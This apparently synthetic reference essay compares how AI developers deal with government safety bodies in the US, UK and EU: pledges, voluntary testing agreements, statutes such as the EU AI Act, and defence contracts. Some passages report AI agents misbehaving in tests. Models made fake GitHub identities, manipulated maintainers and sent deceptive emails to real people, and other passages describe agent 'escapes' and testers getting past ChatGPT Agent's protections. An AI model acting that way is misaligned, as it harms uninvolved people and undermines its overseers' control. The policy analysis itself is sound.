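# How closely and how formally AI developers work with government safety bodies

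## What counts as formal interaction, and who takes part

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign public pledges, let government scientists test models before release, tell officials about accidents, comply with statutes and sell software to armed forces. They usually deal with a safety body, which here means any government organisation that tests AI models, writes standards for them or receives safety reports about them. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries with organisations like Britain's.

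Outside the European Union, most of these dealings are voluntary for developers. The dispute over whether they should be, and over how close testers should be to the companies they test, became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems during testing.

### Formality and closeness

People who argue about the right "degree of interaction" can mean how formal it is or how close it is. One company may work with government testers every week under a document that no court would enforce, while another may have a detailed legal duty to the state and never meet an official. This reference therefore uses its own separate scales for formality and closeness. Governments and companies do not rate their dealings this way.

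Formality is how far an arrangement is written down and backed by law, from an informal talk to a statute. Anyone who has the text can check whether it binds the company, what penalty follows a breach, and whether the company can refuse or withdraw. Closeness is how much access, information and joint work the two sides share, whatever the legal form. The signs of closeness are the depth of access to the model (the public version, a version before release, or one without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests), how much each side tells the other, and whether their staff build or run anything together. In an arm's-length arrangement, which is low in closeness, the safety body sets rules or checks results but does not work alongside the developer.

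A public pledge ranks low on both closeness and formality. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, a voluntary document on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their tools from hacking into other systems. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, signatories face no penalty for breaking their commitments and need not publish their auditors' findings. The companies and their auditors do the checking, so officials see little of it firsthand.

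A testing agreement is a signed, voluntary document under which a developer lets a safety body test its models, often in a pre-deployment evaluation, which tests capabilities or safeguards before public release. The cooperation can be close, but it is not enforceable. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 announcement by NIST, the US standards agency, of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, mentions that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Such access can also be withdrawn. In September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) would not get to test new models from either company. The companies may not have made that decision. In October, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House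 reverses ban*, wrote, citing The Telegraph, that the White House was reversing its own decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. A voluntary arrangement can evidently lapse because a third party objects, even if both signatories want to continue.

A statute such as the EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market, whether or not they agree, and the European Commission's AI Office can fine them up to 3% of global annual turnover. Much of the contact is through documents, which keeps the relationship at arm's length, but the Office can also evaluate models itself, so the law allows closer contact.

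A defence contract involves close and formal interaction. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, a UK government release of 2 December 2026, reports that the defence technology company Arondite won a contract to help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems. The company already works with the Royal Navy's Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade. But Arondite and the ministry work together as supplier and user, so the ministry learns whether the product works on the front line, which is different from learning whether a model is safe. Arondite also does not develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, so the example shows the legal form better than the relationship between a leading AI laboratory and an army.

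Some arrangements are harder to place on the two scales. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told federal agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and it expressly ruled out a licence or permit requirement. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form but points to the mechanisms behind it, including classified benchmarks (standard tests whose content is secret) and a review window that the government manages. The arrangement is low in formality for developers, though possibly very close, while for the agencies the order was an instruction with deadlines.

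CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that the administration finalised the framework in August. The administration had still not released the text as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what a participating company had agreed to or how it could leave.

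Voluntary schemes exist alongside compulsory measures. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes in passing that the same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company deciding whether to decline a voluntary review will presumably have that in mind, and this pressure does not appear in the text of an agreement.

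### The legal instruments

A pledge is a public statement of intent. A company that breaks one loses reputation and perhaps goodwill in government, but faces no other penalty. A memorandum of understanding is more specific. It records what two organisations mean to do together and who will do it, usually without creating legally enforceable duties. The AI Security Institute has one with Google DeepMind for joint research. Public agencies also sign them with each other.

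A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, lets a US government laboratory and a private partner do research jointly. It is more formal than a memorandum because it has a basis in federal law and can settle matters such as who owns the results. The US testing body, now called CAISSI, has had one since February 2025 with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and evaluation infrastructure for AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the first product, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose chemistry, and a research lead at Scale worked alongside CAISSI on the test. Scale then ran about 30 frontier models on it and found that they answered in most cases even when they had recognised the question as potentially dangerous. Arrangements like this one are very close,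 and the joint work is on the test used to measure the models.

In a procurement contract, the government pays and the company delivers, and each side can hold the other to the terms. The British contracts of December 2026 come from a £180 million programme in which companies develop technology for a particular public need, test it in real settings and keep the intellectual property. Because the government can stop paying, such a contract gives it leverage that a safety body with only a testing agreement lacks, though only over companies that want the business.

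A statutory duty applies to a company without its agreement. A legislature defines who falls under the duty, and a company can avoid it only by changing its product or leaving the market. Executive orders and presidential memoranda, which are common in the American material, direct government agencies and are easily mistaken for statutes. Order 14409 states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court, and a later president can cancel such an order in a day.

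### From Bletchley to the renamings

In April 2023 the British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial budget of £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park that November. The United States announced its own institute at the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, argued that AI companies should not "mark their own homework". By then the companies had made voluntary commitments to President Biden on safe and transparent development.

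Government safety bodies gained access to models slowly. In April 2024 Politico reported that many developers had still not opened their most advanced models to testing before release, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many were waiting for the UK and US to agree on common procedures. At a second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form a network of safety institutes. The EU's AI Office dates from the same month. NIST later signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release.

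The British and American institutes and the international network all dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. In February the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute, to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In the US, President Trump had rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January, and in June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that standards imposed in the name of national security would no longer limit innovators. The international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December. The Congressional Research Service also sees an apparent shift in the substance of American policy, from safety in the sense of aligning AI with human values to security against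 threats such as cyberattacks.

In July 2026 the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved UK AISI into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"; Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the text. CAISI so became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in October. The work NIST lists for it still rests on voluntary agreements.

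### The bodies and their powers

UK AISI does research and tests models. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress, it has no legal power to make a company share a model. It depends on the goodwill of the laboratories, but it still gets access. In December 2026, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI confirmed that the institute had tested a pre-release version of its GPT-6.2 Astra. The model solved a cyber test in a little over five hours that the institute had planned to use for months. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, commented on the results and what they meant for British networks, so the safety body is not clearly separate from the security services in the UK either.

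CAISSI has a wider list of tasks but no more power to compel. The centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing. Its tasks are to sign voluntary agreements, lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons, help industry write voluntary standards, assess foreign systems, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The last task is unusual for a body that tests the same companies' products. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), cites two former government officials as saying that the centre's officials now report informally to a White House office.

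The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, handles the classified side. Under Order 14409, its director decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber capabilities. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outsider to catch errors. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, has a supporting role under the order. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, sits above these agencies to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its leaders as the director of national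 intelligence, Jay Clayton; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator; the chief technology officer of the Pentagon, a military customer; and the head of the federal personnel office.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's technology department. It is the only body described so far that can legally require a model's provider to hand over documents and fine a provider that doesn't comply.

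The United States has no federal equivalent, but the law firm Pillsbury points to a series of laws on frontier models in New York and California. It also points to a draft in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. California's statute requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and lets the attorney general seek penalties. New York has given a comparable role to its Department of Financial Services, which, like the California office, was not set up to test AI models.

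### Three tasks in three jurisdictions

The same government often uses different instruments for different tasks. The table names the main ones as they stood in December 2026.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation standards | Voluntary testing agreements with CAISSI; voluntary framework under Order 14409, with classified NSA benchmarks | Voluntary access agreements with UK AISI | Statutory duties under the AI Act, which the AI Office enforces |
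| Incident reporting | Voluntary federal practices; state laws in California and New York | No reporting law specific to AI; voluntary disclosure | Statutory duty under the AI Act to report serious incidents |
| Military use | Presidential memorandum NSPM-11; procurement contracts | Ministry of Defence procurement contracts | No EU instrument: the AI Act exempts purely military systems, and member states buy their own |

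In autumn 2026, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued ten federal recommendations on incidents, which NIST published as guidance on readiness and response in training and evaluation. They cover cases where AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the recommendations range from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting, including notifying the government. There is no federal penalty for failing to notify. Definitions of a reportable incident also differ between regimes, so the same event may trigger a legal duty under EU or California law but only a recommendation at the US federal level.

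NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days after Order 14409, directs the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. It also requires them to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, controllable and operated within the law. Like the order, it binds the agencies and not the companies, whose obligations come from any contracts they sign.

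### Five positions

There are five positions on what these arrangements should look like. Supporters of voluntary testing agreements argue that government scientists learn most, and soonest, when companies give them access willingly. Those who want duties set by law say that access and reporting must not depend on the goodwill of the company being examined or on political shifts in Washington. A third group would leave most of the checking to private auditors, because their capacity can grow with the industry and the government would not have to match industry salaries. Advocates of a national-security partnership think defence and intelligence agencies should handle the gravest risks, because they have the secret knowledge and secure facilities to work on them directly with developers. Supporters of graded engagement think that no single arrangement suits every purpose, and that its form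 should change with the task, the risk or the developer's conduct.

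## The case for voluntary testing agreements

Supporters of voluntary testing agreements think that a government learns most about a new AI model when its developer is willing to show it. The US Commerce Department (which includes NIST), UK AISI and the developers that have signed agreements all take this view. They have mostly argued for it in short public announcements that also advertise the work, citing speed, technical skill, secret knowledge and trust.

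### Speed, skill, secrets and trust

The parties to a voluntary agreement can change it as soon as both want to, whereas a statute has to go back through a legislature. NIST said its May 2026 agreements had "the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". The American record supports the point about speed, since by that month the agency had renegotiated both of its earlier agreements and added three more without needing a vote in Congress.

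Few people know how to break a frontier model's defences, and governments have hired some of them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes the staff of CAISI (the American centre's name at the time) as leading scientists in machine learning and cybersecurity. UK AISI makes a similar claim about its specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Microsoft gave this kind of expertise as its reason for signing. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said CAISI's technical, scientific and national-security expertise complements the company's internal testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

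Secret knowledge is probably the government advantage that private testers would find hardest to match. A developer can check whether its model explains a chemical process that is already in textbooks. But even if it employs people with security clearances, it has no intelligence service of its own, so it can't easily know which missing step is holding back a particular hostile state. An intelligence agency might know. NIST's agreements allow testing in classified settings, so officials who have such knowledge can use it without passing it to the company.

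Trust matters because the most useful test material is also the most sensitive. A company is more likely to share a version of its model that refuses nothing if it expects help fixing problems rather than a fine. The UK AI Security Institute seems to have this in mind in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which says the work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers secure their systems. This part of the case is hard to check because nobody can observe what the same companies would have shared if the law had required it.

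### How a test proceeds

A test starts with a conversation between the developer and the safety body. Since CAISI is industry's main federal contact, a developer with a nearly finished model knows whom to call. Officials can also request a test, but the developer largely controls the timing, because outsiders often don't know that an unreleased model exists.

The developer then hands over a version of the model, which should depend on what the testers want to find out. If the model has its ordinary safeguards, they learn how well those withstand attempts to get round them. If the developer has reduced or removed the safeguards, as American developers frequently do for CAISI, the testers learn what the model could do for someone who had got round them or stolen the model. This may show, for example, that a model that normally refuses every question about nerve agents is able to answer them.

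Evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's staff in testing models, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. An official who knows about pathogens or network intrusion can therefore examine a model without moving to NIST. Developers and the government both have secrets to protect during this work. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

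After the test, the developer learns about weaknesses and can fix them, which NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". NIST also wants the results to help the government understand what the models can do and how American companies compare with foreign ones. However, if a finding depends on classified information, officials may be unable to explain it fully to the developer's staff who lack clearance.

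The agreements also cover assessments after release. By then, users have connected the model to other software and attackers have had time to look for weaknesses, so pre-release results may be out of date.

A developer remains free to ignore nearly all of this. It can leave a flaw unrepaired, release the model on the planned date and decline to submit its next model for testing, and CAISI cannot fine it. But if it ignored a warning and harm followed, it would find it hard to explain why it had gone ahead. The government could also use powers outside the agreement, as it did when the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model.

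### From two American agreements to five

The first American agreements date from August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements aimed to assess the models' capabilities and risks and to develop ways of reducing those risks, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Elizabeth Kelly, then the institute's director, said that safety "is essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation".

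The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed their terms. The renamed centre continued testing and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. A spokesperson told Axios that the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). NIST said the updated agreements followed directives from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

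On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The timing complicates the argument that companies sign out of goodwill. A day earlier, news outlets had reported that the administration was considering pre-clearance, which would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Officials were also worried about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking capabilities, and Anthropic confirmed to MeriTalk that it was discussing the model with them. A company that feared compulsory approval had a good reason to volunteer for something milder. It isn't known whether that fear influenced any of the three, but supporters can't assume that companies would have signed as readily without the prospect of a stricter rule.

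CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The count shows that the arrangement leads to actual testing, but not how many models CAISI tested or what it found, and it may include models already on the market. American officials did not specify which models they had tested or what they had changed in the agreements, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. However, OpenAI confirmed that it had supplied GPT-5.5 for national-security testing before release.

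### The British arrangements

UK AISI's arrangements resemble CAISI's. Developers choose whether to take part, testers can receive models without their usual protections, and the findings go back to the company. The stated aims differ slightly, since NIST also wants to track international competition, which is not one of UK AISI's two purposes. UK AISI is also in a weaker position because Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so a British minister has less to offer them or threaten them with. In September 2026, UK AISI reportedly faced losing access to new models from both.

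The British tests also show that deep access can be dangerous. In July 2026 UK AISI ran cybersecurity evaluations on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the models internet access and switched off key classifiers that block dangerous activity. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate software maintainers there, and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI traced the actions to a few connected behaviours and is building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

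This episode can support either side. Government scientists saw behaviour they might have missed with the model's filters on, which is the reason for requesting access without them. But people unconnected to the test became its targets, and the expertise that supporters praise did not prevent that.

### The June 2026 order and the August framework

The White House added a second voluntary scheme in the summer of 2026, after President Trump abruptly declined to sign a first draft in May. That draft, which Gizmodo obtained for *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, would have let companies give the government access up to 90 days before wider release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the versions by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days.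 It also added the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, to the officials who had to be consulted on the scheme.

Section 3 of Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design the framework and the classified cyber benchmarks that determine which models it covers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The two can then jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Anthropic had already taken a similar step on its own in April, when it announced that it would give Mythos to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences, according to CBS News.

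The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which could be considerably earlier than the public release that press accounts usually cite. CAISI had announced agreements for pre-deployment evaluation a month before the order, although Ropes & Gray called the order the administration's first direct engagement with such evaluation. The new scheme's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, while CAISI also tests for risks such as chemical weapons. The order neither requires a developer to act on a bad result nor lets an official hold back the release.

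Less is certain about the framework itself, because its text was not public and the details come from people who knew about White House briefings for companies. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. White House staff went through the finished version with companies on 4 August.

Several of them described the framework for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models, whose developers keep control of the model files, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that took part could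 lose the use of its best model for a month. Officials from various parts of the administration would run the review. Nolan's source confirmed that the main terms lacked clear definitions, but she took some other details from Axios, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Results from a nearly finished version are more likely to apply to the model the public will get, but testing that late leaves the developer less time to fix serious problems. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. The government can test those without an agreement, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but only after release, when nobody can recall the copies.

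Some critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will prefer models with apparent government approval. A company could then lose business because it declined to join or was never invited. These objections matter for the supporters' argument because a company that joins for fear of losing sales may be less forthcoming than one that wants its model tested.

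### Flaws that testers found in 2025

The best evidence for the agreements comes from flaws that companies fixed. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The testers combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with weaknesses specific to AI and got past the product's protections about half the time. They reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. CyberScoop, also relying on OpenAI, reports two new vulnerabilities and says the company already used selected outside testers to look for flaws in its products, so CAISI evidently found something the existing checks had missed.

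UK AISI did similar work with OpenAI, and both safety bodies worked with Anthropic to find and repair vulnerabilities. This experience has since been useful beyond those companies. According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the ten federal recommendations on AI incidents draw partly on the American centre's secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards.

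These accounts come from the participants, who have an interest in showing that the cooperation works. They support the claim about technical skill well enough, because OpenAI gains little by admitting that outsiders broke into its product. They are weaker evidence that goodwill is enough, because making a repair in one day doesn't show that a company would hold back a profitable model for months on a tester's advice.

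### What developers promise in their own frameworks

Without a testing agreement or a statute, a government would have to rely on what companies promise in their own safety frameworks. These are published policies on how a developer identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Twelve developers published one after the Seoul summit of 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit.

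The assessment used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% if it meets the highest standard, and "we may" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed them all. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

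One criterion concerns sharing information with governments and other companies. Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, both scored 90%. Anthropic had committed to notifying a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its then-standard level, and to sharing worrying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities with bodies such as AI safety institutes. G42 promised to give the Emirati government detailed information, though SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, so its score warrants some caution. Amazon scored 75%. Google DeepMind scored 50%, partly because it referred only to "appropriate government authorities". Seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less, including OpenAI, which scored 10% because it mentioned working with government without specifying what it would share.

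OpenAI's low score reflects only its written framework, because that is all Stelling and colleagues assessed. They warn that a company may do more or less than it promises. OpenAI had been working with CAISI for about a year when it described the ChatGPT Agent tests, so supporters of testing agreements can fairly say that its cooperation went well beyond its framework. The same may prove true of xAI. In its February 2025 framework, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the August version it said only that it "may" do so, but nine months later it signed with CAISI.

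Developers also make different commitments about test results in their frameworks. Their transparency scores ranged from 0% to 77%, but all twelve scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write reports independently and without suppression. A safety body would therefore need to secure that freedom in the agreement itself.

The scores are also partly out of date. They cover the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with one that dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A developer can rewrite its framework alone but needs the government's consent to change a testing agreement. Either side can still end the agreement, however, and if OpenAI did so, the framework that SaferAI scored would commit it to sharing almost nothing specific with the government.

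## The case for duties set by law

A developer has the most reason to keep government testers away when it expects a bad result or is short of time before a launch. A voluntary scheme lets it do so, and supporters of legal duties think this is the scheme's main weakness. Some developers partly agree. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, accepts that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments".

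### Competitors, exits and accountability

A company that delays a release to repair a flaw may lose customers to a rival that skips such repairs. If the law requires the same work of both, the careful company loses less by doing it. Without a law, companies' promises differ widely, as SaferAI's comparison of their safety frameworks showed.

Companies can also withdraw promises, as xAI and Anthropic have done in later versions of their frameworks. A company that dislikes a statute can lobby against it, challenge it in court or leave the market, but each takes time, and leaving the European Union would mean giving up a market of about 450 million people.

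A statute also has a text that legislators vote on, anyone can read, and a court can interpret. The White House's August 2026 framework for testing models had none of these features when companies were deciding whether to join. Secrecy can hurt developers too. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In one known intervention, the administration demanded that Anthropic suspend access to a model. A company in that position might prefer a statute that limits what officials can demand.

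Finally, a regulator with legal powers can get information from a company without having to stay on good terms with it. The European Commission had no such powers over model developers until August 2026. By that May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the Mythos model without getting access, while OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber unprompted. UK AISI, which has no legal powers, had already tested Mythos. Supporters of voluntary agreements can fairly cite that as a success, but both bodies needed Anthropic's consent, and only UK AISI had obtained it.

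### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market wherever their developers are based. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a provider's basic duties are to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

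The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission of the model, test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence.

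The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. Until then, the Act doesn't treat competitors quite equally, because two competing models can face different rules if one came out a few weeks before the other.

### From a question to a fine

The Commission has four main powers over these providers. Article 91 of the Act lets it request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

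If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly when the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access to the model through an API (a software connection) or to its source code.

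The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, lets the Commission request a model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) and the means to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for all the access that the provider's own staff have, and more. It can also tell the provider to turn off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. As written, these powers allow closer access than American developers give CAISSI when they lend it versions of their models with reduced safeguards.

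Under *Article 93* the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers its own remedy during a dialogue, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission take interim measures before any formal proceedings, on preliminary evidence of a breach. In particular, it can keep a model off the market, a power that no American testing agreement gives officials.

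*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover. The Commission can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request, refusing access or ignoring a requested measure. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

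### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, and although it requires providers to assess systemic risks, it doesn't explain how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025, fills in the details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and report to the AI Office on each new model.

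Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act's duties bind them either way. A signatory can show that it meets the Act by following the Code, while a company that doesn't sign has to show this another way. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all three chapters of the Code. When it opened for signature in the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any, citing legal uncertainty. The European Commission says most relevant providers have signed. Meta and xAI must still meet the legal duties covered by the chapters they declined, whereas a company that refuses a British or American testing agreement has no duty to the testers.

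### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began gently. The Commission says it prefers to use "technical compliance dialogues" with providers first, and it keeps its formal powers for cases where those dialogues aren't enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the office had asked them how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In another set, the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many developers had published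 little or nothing about their training data. Chinese companies also received requests in August, according to Arab48. This supports the argument about equal treatment, because no Chinese developer has announced a testing agreement with CAISSI.

It is unclear how binding these first requests, titled "Simple request for information", were. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls them legally binding, but explains that companies may leave a "simple" request unanswered under a separate part of the Act, on AI systems. Article 91 contains no such exception for general-purpose models, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to answer. Euractiv nevertheless reports that the Commission would repeat an unanswered request before the company risked a fine.

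The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins by AI agents. By 9 October it had demanded information about them from OpenAI and Anthropic (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026), and on 6 November it sent both companies further questions. In an interview in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. In such cases, a legal duty to report can't get the Commission that information.

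The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not announced any fine or any evaluation under Article 92.

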